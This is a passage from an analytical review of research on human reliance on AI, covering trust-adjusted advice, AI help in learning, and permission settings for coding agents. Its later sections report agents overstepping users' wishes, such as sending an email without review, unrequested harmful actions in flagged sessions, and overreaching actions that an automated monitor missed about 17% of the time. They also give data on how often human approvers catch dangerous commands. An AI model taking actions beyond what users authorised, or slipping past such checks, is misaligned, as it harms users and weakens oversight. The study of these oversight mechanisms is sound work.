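Automatic mode has the lowest average if *f* is below about 11%. Adaptable mode is best from 11% to 17%, intermediate mode from 17% to 77%, and manual mode only above 77%. In the experiment, *f* was about 10%, because each 20-minute run included two faults. A real plant should have far fewer faults, so full automation would be clearly best on this measure.

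But the calculation treats every second out of range as equally harmful. If each out-of-range second after a fault did ten times as much damage as any other, adaptable mode would do better than automatic mode once *f* reached about 1.2%. The argument for keeping people involved therefore depends more on how much damage a failure can do than on how well people perform on average.

The trade-off may not hold in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find it when licensed nuclear operators worked in a realistic simulator. Only four of the 16 participants at Idaho had operated an industrial process before, and Le Blanc and colleagues themselves recommended further experiments with professional operators. Professionals may keep track of an automated process in ways that novices don't.

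The Idaho experiment also supports the worry that people can't tell which level suits them. Participants' ratings of their own performance followed their results fairly well from one run to the next. But their average ratings were about the same in all four modes, even though they had much less control of routine work in manual mode. They described the adaptable mode as the least complex and said it left them the most spare attention. Someone with those impressions might reasonably choose that mode without noticing that they recovered from faults more slowly in it.

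### Assistance that responds to trust

Some researchers have revived the adaptive approach for AI advice. Their systems leave every decision to the person but change when the advice appears or what comes with it.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adjusted an AI's advice according to how much people trusted it. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

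Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis on the next problem. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore had the assistant support its answer with an explanation when trust was below 5, and give reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tried this first with simulated advice and then with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. The results for the language model cover problems where the person first disagreed with the AI and had low or high trust in it:

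| Outcome | Ordinary advice | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answer correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements, though each version had only 30 participants. The versions are also harder to compare because explanations can change how much people trust the assistant afterwards, so moments of low and high trust may have occurred in different people or on different problems in each version.

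With the simulated advice, always giving supporting explanations was less useful and made the doctors less accurate. Making people wait ten seconds before giving their final answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers showed the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice. The message didn't help, and it would be hard to defend as a way to win back trust, because no extra reasoning was taking place.

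In ordinary use, people don't rate their trust after every decision, and they often don't find out whether they were right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction itself, such as how often the AI had recently been correct. The best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none of the five was good at detecting low or high trust.

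Trust is also an imperfect guide to when people need a warning. The simulated assistant was right 64% or 71% of the time, depending on the version, so a trust rating of 9 was probably too high. The same rating would be sensible for an assistant that is right 97% of the time, and objections to its answers might do more harm than good. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the assistant's actual reliability. They also recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust, since a company could use the same information to persuade people to accept bad advice.

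### Identifying people who over-rely

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard looked for over-reliance directly in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025). They used *probe questions*, on which the AI's recommendation is deliberately wrong. Participants had 20 minutes to choose medicines for as many imaginary aliens as they could, solving a logic puzzle for each one.

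In the first experiment, with 147 people, two easy probes were enough to tell with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the half that over-relied more. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers sorted people by all their answers in the first half of the session, including those to the probes.

In the second experiment, 526 people answered two probes and then received advice under one of four policies. The personalised policy showed over-reliers the AI's advice before they answered if the AI was certain, and showed them no advice if it was uncertain. It nearly always showed the others advice before they answered. A second policy swapped the two groups' rules, a third always showed advice first, and a fourth varied the help at random. The table shows how far people scored above or below the AI alone, in percentage points.

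| Policy | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Rules swapped | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice always first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Over-reliers, whom the personalised policy was meant to help, did significantly better with it than with any other policy. The differences between policies were not significant for the other participants or for the group as a whole.

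The rule for over-reliers helped them by removing all the wrong advice, which no real system can do. It worked this way because the researchers treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. The other participants also did well when the swapped policy gave them this rule, scoring 8 points above the AI. A system that could identify its own mistakes could hide them from everyone, without needing to find out who over-relies. A fairer test would use an AI whose confidence is only a rough guide to its accuracy.

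The personalised policy may even have led some careful people to rely too much on the AI. Among participants whom the probes had not identified as over-reliers, those given the personalised policy later followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 18% for those given random help. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that the random mixture, which sometimes made people work alone or answer first, gave them time to learn to check the AI. The analysis was exploratory, but the result fits the earlier evidence that people's first experiences with automation shape how they use it.

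If the clinician approves several of the wrong treatments suggested for invented patients, the hospital could give her more time per case. Hiding the uncertain recommendations from her would be riskier, because she would miss some that are right and still see some confident ones that are wrong.

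## Choosing one's own amount of help while learning

The clinician mainly has to get each treatment right, but a junior doctor at the same hospital also has to learn. If she reads the system's diagnosis before working out her own, she will probably make fewer mistakes today. She will also get less practice, and in five years she may be less able to notice when the system is wrong.

Researchers can't detect this loss from the scores people achieve with an AI, so they have to test people without it. Learners can also miss the loss, because they see immediately that help made a task easier but may not find out until an exam that they never learned to do it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that high-school students who practised maths with unguided access to the language model GPT-4 did worse in later exams without it. A version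 that encouraged students to work on the problem instead of giving them the answer did less harm. Yet the students with unguided access felt they had learned as much as their classmates, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

### The chess experiment

Students may over-rely on help even when they know how it affects them. In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani had more than 200 fairly committed members of chess clubs use a training app for 12 weeks, alongside lessons with their coaches. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that the 216 students had trained for at least a year, that about half were 18 or younger, and that they could earn bonuses of up to $150.

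In the app described on the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all students played against a chess engine set to their level. At critical positions, the app alerted the student that there was a best move, without revealing it. After the student moved, the app either confirmed the choice or showed the better move and explained it. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button that showed the best move on demand, with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

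Students without the button improved by 64%, and students with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that tests weeks after the training still showed a difference. Both groups learned more than students outside the study who had no access to the app, so the button seems to have reduced the benefit of training but not eliminated it.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that students with the button played better in training games at first, but the others eventually caught up. Students pressed the button about five times per game in the first week. By the twelfth week, they pressed it 11 times, or once every three or four moves. Asking for help was harmful when a problem was hard for the student but within reach. It made little difference on very easy or very hard problems, presumably because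 students had little to learn from struggling with either.

Students with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many reported that using it made them feel less accomplished. Less practice probably explains part of the result. If learning were proportional to the number of games, 24% fewer games would have cut a gain of 64% to about 49%, which is still well above the 30% these students achieved.

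One student told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When the researchers asked students with the button what training they would choose in future, 40% picked "no tips", the most common answer.

Beginners and advanced players both over-relied on the button. It reduced learning much less for more motivated students, measured by how many hours a week they had spent on chess before the study, but even the most motivated learned less with it than without it.

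### Control or solutions?

Poulidis advises organisations to "resist the urge to give users unlimited control". The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because students with the button differed from the other group in two ways. They could decide when to get help, and they could see the best move before trying to find it.

| What the student sees before moving | The app chooses when | The student chooses when |
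|---|---|---|
| An alert that a best move exists | 64% gain | Not tested |
| The best move itself | Not tested | 30% gain (with automatic alerts as well) |

Testing the two remaining combinations would show whether control or the solutions reduced learning. If students who could request only alerts also learned little, control would be the problem. If students learned little when the app revealed moves without a request, designers could keep the button but have it give hints, because the solutions would be the problem.

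The two features probably also work together. Students revealed twice as many moves in the twelfth week as in the first, which they could do only because they controlled a source of complete answers. An app that revealed moves on a fixed schedule would not have produced that increase.

### People who ask for answers and people who ask for hints

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied what happens when people lose AI help. Their three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, had 1,222 participants. In the second experiment, about half of the participants could use the language model GPT-5 while they solved 11 fraction problems. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning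 and set three more problems.

People who had been given the AI solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for people who hadn't. They also skipped slightly more (10% against 7%), but that difference could be due to chance. The first experiment found larger gaps, of 17 percentage points in problems solved and 9 in problems skipped. However, it excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and people with the AI could pass that check without knowing how to do fractions.

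At the end of the second experiment, people with the AI reported how they had used it:

| Use of the AI | Number of people | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so we can't conclude from the table that hints are safe and answers aren't. The 37 people who ignored the AI had no more help than the 277 who never had it, yet they solved 12 percentage points more. They were probably better at fractions or keener to begin with. The people who asked for answers solved 12 points fewer than those without AI, and some of that gap may also come from earlier differences between people. The groups did not differ significantly on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems.

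The random assignment shows that access to the AI did some harm, but it can't show that the people who asked for answers would have done better if they had asked for hints.

The loss of persistence could also have another explanation. A comment on Glessmer's page points out that participants earned the same whatever they did, so they had little reason to start thinking hard once the AI was gone. The chess students had already been trying to improve at the game for at least a year, which makes their results more relevant to education.

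### More help or less help

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, come closer to separating control from content by letting people decide when to ask for help but randomly varying how much they got. The 132 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional help, then alone again. Help revealed the correct position of one object in one group and of three objects in another. People could ask once per puzzle, and asking reduced the point for solving it by a fifth.

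People who could reveal three positions did better while they had the help, and afterwards they did about as well as people who had never had any. Revealing one position made no difference while help was available, and afterwards people did somewhat worse than those who had never had help. Both effects were of borderline significance, but neither suggests that revealing less of the solution protects learning. A single randomly chosen position differs from a chess alert, however, because it gives away part of the answer without showing people where they need to think.

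How often people asked for help was more clearly related to what they learned. Wu and colleagues compared people who asked on more than 40% of puzzles with people of similar initial performance who never asked. In the final phase, the frequent askers took longer per puzzle (116 seconds against 78) and placed fewer objects correctly (4.15 against 4.99). People who asked less often did about as well as similar people who never asked. But people who find puzzles hard are likely to ask more, and matching people on a few early puzzles may not fully correct for that.

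Among people who could reveal three positions, those who started out stronger asked for help later and more selectively, and learned more. Weaker participants asked earlier and more often, and rated their own ability higher when the AI was available. In the chess experiment, by contrast, skill gave no protection. Perhaps the small charge for each request encouraged the stronger puzzle-solvers to be selective.

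### Making students wait

If asking for help early harms learning, students should learn more when they have to work alone first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, predicted this before their experiment and found the opposite. They gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. One group had only the text, another could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after the first 10 minutes.

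Students took the test without the text or the tutor. Those who had continuous access to the tutor while learning scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without AI. Those who had to wait for it scored 0.13 higher, which could be chance. The difference between the two AI groups was borderline (*p* = 0.066), although the paper's abstract calls it significant. This result is weak evidence that waiting did harm, but it makes a large benefit from waiting unlikely.

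Students with continuous access gradually asked more questions as they read. Those who had to wait sent a burst of long prompts as soon as the tutor became available, and Fischer and colleagues think this disrupted their studying. The delayed group also had the tutor for only 15 minutes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from that of having less time with it.

These students had little to gain from shortcuts. They couldn't finish early or browse the internet, and they earned €0.25 for each correct answer on the test. They also had to remember what the tutor explained, whereas in the chess app, pressing the button produced a better move immediately. Self-control mattered in the economics experiment too, where the tutor mainly benefited students who knew less at the start and those who reported less procrastination.

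Hamsa Bastani, one of the chess researchers, suggests making students wait perhaps 30 seconds for a hint or limiting their requests per session. Either might work, but the chess experiment tested neither, and the economics experiment shows that a sensible-looking restriction can fail.

Taking the decision away from students also has risks. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a five-week experiment on compulsory AI feedback with 121 high-school physics students. Low achievers who received AI-generated hints improved considerably, but high achievers made no significant progress, and their self-regulated learning (roughly, how well they managed their own study) fell by about half a standard deviation.

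### Choosing what to get feedback on

Learners can also choose badly when no shortcut is available. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 players on the chess website Lichess over more than five years. The site offers a free AI analysis of finished games, which rates every move and shows the best one. Since the game is over, the analysis can't replace the effort of playing it. Even so, only 29% of players analysed any of their first 50 games.

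Players who used the analysis improved more than those who didn't, but they were also more skilled and more motivated. After adjusting for these differences, Riedl and Bogert found that the analysis had no average effect on learning. The result comes from a statistical adjustment rather than a randomised test, but it is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons between people who seek help and people who don't, including the one between hints and answers.

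An earlier version of the paper, Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, reported that players were far more likely to seek feedback after successes than after failures. It also found that feedback on failures improved their later performance, while feedback on successes made it worse. If these findings are right, many players chose the more pleasant feedback and missed the more useful kind.

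### Helping students ask

Designers can also leave students free to ask questions and help them ask better ones. *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot add-on that checks whether a question specifies both the knowledge the student needs and the kind of help they want, such as a worked example or a direct answer. If it doesn't, the add-on prompts the student to revise the question before sending it and suggests options based on their code and the conversation. The prompts fade as students start to write specific questions on their own.

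Many students seem to need this. In a classroom study with 44 undergraduates, fewer than a quarter of questions were specific in both ways. A vague question such as "how do I do this?" can produce a complete solution that the student didn't want.

Jin and colleagues then trained 40 college students to ask specific questions and had them do three web-programming tasks with a chatbot. Half the students also had HelpCoach. They asked more specific questions than the others, even counting only their first drafts, and a week later they remembered more, by 1.1 standard deviations. With only 20 students in each group, the true difference in memory could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 1.8, but even the lower figure would be worthwhile.

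HelpCoach is a form of cognitive forcing that applies to the request instead of the answer. Students stay in control because they can still choose a direct answer. But it might have done little for the chess students, because pressing a button for the best move is already a specific request, and they knew how it would affect their learning.

### Why an unused button can be a burden

A simple defence of the button is that nobody has to press it. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, use an economic model to show how this defence can fail. In the model, a junior researcher chooses between a short-term project that pays off now and a more valuable long-term project that pays off later. She can do either alone, which lets her build skill, or with AI, which doesn't. Passing up an immediate reward takes self-control:

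cost of self-control = strength of temptation × (best immediate reward available − immediate reward of the chosen option)²

Suppose she can expect a reward of 0.4 now from the short-term project or 0.8 later from the long-term one if she works alone. With AI, she could expect 0.9 now, and the strength of temptation is 0.8. The table uses these invented numbers to show what each project is worth to her if she works alone.

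| Project | No AI available | AI available but unused |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.67 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.15 |
| Short-term | 0.4 − 0 = 0.40 | 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.20 |

Even if the learner cares enough about building skill never to use the AI, having it available makes her worse off because she has a bigger reward to resist. It also leads her to settle for the short-term project instead of the long-term one she would choose without AI.

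In the model, having AI available sometimes leads the researcher to acquire skill she otherwise wouldn't. The model also treats all AI help as doing the task for her, so it can't represent a tutor that gives hints. But it explains why a sensible student might want the help button removed, because deciding on every move whether to press it is tiring even for someone who usually resists.

### Autonomy, paternalism and the developers' rules

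Removing the chess button would be a mild form of paternalism, which means restricting people's choices for their own good. The students had joined a club to get better at chess, so the restriction would serve a goal they already had, and they could still use a chess engine elsewhere.

The case against restricting help is partly that it is hard to know which restrictions will work. Fischer and colleagues, who study this subject, wrongly predicted which one would help. A rule that suits the average student will also be wrong for some, such as someone who plays only for fun or who needs one answer to get on with the rest of an assignment. A general-purpose chatbot also often can't tell whether the user wants to learn at all or, like the employee with the late project, may only want an email finished.

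*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but should not encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. Whether reliance is acceptable depends largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may or may not want to learn programming.

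OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, has changed its emphasis. The 2025 version aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool, as far as was safe and feasible. The version announced on 29 October 2026, in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values, one of which is to facilitate human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

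The chess button fits the older wording of OpenAI's Model Spec better than the newer wording, because it gave students more ways to use the app but left them less able to play without it. The change in wording may matter little in practice, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the two versions similar overall.

The new text also warns against paternalism. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how users might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think. For example, it can mention that someone might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the person might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

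### Would students endorse their reliance on reflection?

Both companies therefore want models to take into account what people would think on reflection. On reflection, the chess students thought they were relying on the button too much, and many would have preferred training without tips.

How the model should respond is less clear. Pointing out the consequences, as OpenAI suggests, works for someone who hasn't thought of them. The chess students had thought of them and pressed the button anyway. A reminder before each move would have given them no new information, and they might soon have ignored it.

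The maths students, by contrast, felt they had learned as much as their classmates, so they would probably have endorsed their reliance on the chatbot. Reflection helps only if people know how the help affects their learning. A short weekly test without AI could show them this, and would be more useful than a general warning about dependence.

People may also endorse each request for help but not the total amount. Revealing one move does almost no harm, and a student might reasonably want it after a long day, but the same student can regret making 11 requests in every game. A model that evaluates each request separately could approve all of them, so the test has to apply to a pattern of use over weeks.

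It isn't clear that what people say on reflection should always outweigh what they do. Students can say in a survey that they use the button too much, or choose "no tips" for training that will never happen, without giving anything up. Some may have enjoyed winning more than they admitted. A real offer to switch off the button for the following week would show how many of them wanted less help.

Such an offer would also be a better basis for restricting help than a prediction about what students would want. Before a game, a student could decide that the app may reveal at most two moves, or that it may reveal a move only after she has looked for one herself for a minute, and the app would enforce her decision. Players in the Rush Hour experiment made a similar choice when they set a timer for the AI's help. Changes to the limit could take effect the next day, because if she could cancel it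 at any moment, she would face the same temptation as before. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, but it would keep her in charge without making her decide again on every move.

The employee could do the same if she wants to get better at writing difficult emails. The program would ask for her own version before showing a draft, except on days when she chose in the morning to skip the practice.

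## Autonomy settings and approval prompts in AI agents

An AI agent could handle the employee's whole problem with the late project. It would read the project files, work out a realistic date, change the team's schedule, email the client and put a follow-up call in her calendar. That might take 40 actions, and some, like sending the email, can't be undone, so she has to decide beforehand which actions need her permission.

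### Four ways to give permission

Coding agents offer the most detailed settings for this. They read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, where a bad command can delete months of work. Two widely used ones are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Their users can give permission in four main ways:

- *Approve each action:* before it changes a file or runs a command, the agent shows an *approval prompt*, a request that the user allow or refuse its next action.
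- *Approve a plan:* the agent describes what it intends to do and waits for the user to accept.
- *Let an automated check decide:* a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it considers risky.
- *Approve everything in advance:* the agent acts without asking.

An approval prompt before each action makes that action a soft intervention, meaning it takes effect only if the user consents. If the user approves a whole plan instead, only the plan is a soft intervention, because its steps then take effect without further consent.

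Users can combine these methods. Anthropic's documentation describes a keyboard shortcut for switching between them during a session, so a user can approve a plan and then let the agent work alone. Codex has separate settings for when the agent must ask for approval and who answers. According to OpenAI's documentation, the agent can ask before running any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave a restricted area of the computer, or never. Either the user or a second agent can answer.

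OpenAI calls the second agent, which answers approval requests in place of the user, "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the restricted area stays the same whoever answers. The rules don't change, but the user no longer decides individual cases. The option exists because people disliked the alternatives. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that Codex users previously had to choose between approving actions frequently and giving the agent full access.

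Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and found other controls. Some let people pause the agent, take over its work halfway, or write rules about when it must ask. The researchers want regulators to protect such controls, since a developer could otherwise remove them for convenience or under market pressure.

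### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) classify agents by the role each agent leaves to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

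They illustrate the roles with one agent and one request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level and role | Division of work | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps | The user looks for reports, while the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over | The user edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
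| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for advice | The user comments on the plan and the findings, and the agent revises them |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential action | The user supplies a password and confirms the report's format |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or shut it down | The user receives a finished report |

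At level 3 of this scale, the agent leads and the person advises as a "consultant." The term can be confusing because *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also lists a scale on which the consultant is the AI, which acts only when a person calls on it.

A user who approves an agent's plan is a consultant if they can only request changes, and a collaborator if they can edit the plan and take over some of the work. A user who relies on an automated check is an approver, because the agent returns to them only when the check keeps blocking it. A user who approves everything in advance is close to being an observer (level 5), but most coding agents still let the user interrupt and redirect them, which level 5 does not allow.

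Approving each action is harder to assign to a level. The user does an approver's job, but far more often than at level 4. If they also plan the work and give the agent one small task at a time, they are closer to an operator. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of someone's role. A person who clicks "allow" a hundred times while the agent follows a plan they never read has less say than one who rewrote the plan and then let the agent run unattended. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop approvers from rubber-stamping requests.

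### What users choose

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks something or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

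That is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with less favorable explanations. Users who approve each action can correct the agent by refusing, while those who have turned the prompts off can only interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the agent several times a day.

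The reasons for interrupting suggest that at least some interruptions were real oversight. People supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. When an agent stops in this way, its user acts as a consultant, whatever the permission setting.

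Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

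The agent did less per message when people made more of the decisions. Each message led to about eight actions when people made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions. Messages from people whom the model rated as experts in the task led to 12 actions each, compared with five for novices, presumably because experts knew enough to give instructions the agent could follow for longer.

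The shares don't measure how much each decision mattered. A person could make 80% of the execution decisions while the agent decides to delete a database.

### What approval prompts achieve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented.

An approval rate of 97%, like the clinician's 120 signatures, doesn't show whether people would catch a harmful action. Anthropic tested this by inserting a case that nobody should approve, and the hospital could run a similar test.

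A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no effect. Anthropic also ran its automated check, called auto mode, on the same commands. The table is reconstructed from the published totals.

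| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check stopped 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness or habit may explain the decline, but not the low starting rate, so asking for approval less often would not by itself have made them good reviewers.

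The testers weren't working on their own projects, which is the main reason to doubt that other people would do as badly. They had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment, and some may have assumed it was disposable. A programmer whose own files are at risk would probably look harder, but may also see hundreds of prompts a day and be in a hurry. The experiment didn't measure how these differences balance out, so 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for ordinary users.

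Among real work sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own setting, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Flagged sessions also aren't representative of all sessions.

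*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, gives a less favourable picture of the check. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do catch such actions. Anthropic calls switching to the check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

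These results make a strong case that the check works better than inattentive approval, but they don't show that it works better than a careful person working on something they care about. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells the agent and reports that teams using the check complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program).

### The new default

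The automated check was optional when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March, and the default setting still asked about every file change and command. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the individual and team plans have used the check unless the user or an administrator has specified another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default, so the change also affects people who never write code.

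Users can still switch back to approving each action, and the agent automatically returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Some restrictions are tighter than before. For example, the check is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to change the setting or run the command themselves.

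Auto mode's effect on users' control depends on how they handled permissions before. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with all permission checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let commands through, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores these rules while it is on, so these people now have more protection than they had chosen. People who clicked "allow" without reading have lost a safeguard that did little. People who reviewed prompts carefully lose some control, and they have to notice the change to reverse it.

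The old default wasn't neutral either, because it made everyone approve actions until they found the setting that turned the prompts off. But users had to change that setting before the agent could proceed without them. As with other defaults, many will keep the one they are given, so future figures on automatic approval will be weaker evidence of what users want than the rise from 20% to 40% was.

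Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In February, it argued against laws that require a person to approve every action, saying they would create friction without necessarily improving safety. The experiment with testers supports this argument. If a hospital or bank had to show a prompt for every action, its staff could end up approving thousands of them with very little review.

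Agents could limit approval prompts to actions that seem irreversible instead of dropping the prompts entirely. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% seemed irreversible, so an agent following this rule would ask about one action in 125.

### Actions that people want to approve

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) examines which actions people want an agent to ask about first. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

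| Task | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students mentioned this as a concern. One had told the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review in case something needed adding or removing. The researchers call this *delegation regret*, which is regret that the agent did more than the person would have authorised, rather than that it made a mistake.

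The concept is useful, but the evidence that regret is separate from quality is weaker than the paper suggests. The email was also the task students rated least successful, at 3.70 out of 5 compared with at least 4.30 for every other task, so some of their discomfort may have come from a mediocre email.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people care more about whether an action is irreversible and visible to others than about how much is at stake. Submitting the wrong assignment could harm a student more than sending an awkward email, yet few people wanted to approve the file check. But the agent only identified the file and left the student to submit it. The two tasks therefore differ in several ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered.

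They recommend separate permissions for different kinds of action. An agent might always ask before sending an email, ask once for permission to write files, and search folders without asking. They also warn that people given too many options may allow everything, as many Claude Code users did with their standing rules.

People who want to approve an agent's actions may not review them well. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to the quality of review. Their 450 participants gave an agent personal information, including facts they didn't want certain people to know. The agent then wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives.

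Some participants had to approve every message, and others could only watch. For the rest, the agent sent messages by itself but asked for approval when a separate model detected private information. Access to personal information also ranged from full to none.

When the agent had access to everything, people it asked only about detected risks worried less about privacy and trusted it more than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they actually had less control. People who could only watch were about as worried as those who approved every message.

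Afterwards, 68% of participants who were asked only when a risk was detected could correctly tell whether the agent's messages had revealed private information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched. Each group had about 150 people, so the six-point gap between the first two could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that approving every message gave no visible advantage.

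People can also feel more in control than they are. The detector missed about 16% of the messages that contained private information, and an agent that asks only about detected risks sends those messages without asking. People who experienced a missed warning trusted the agent less, so some of them noticed the miss.

### Control over plans and control over steps

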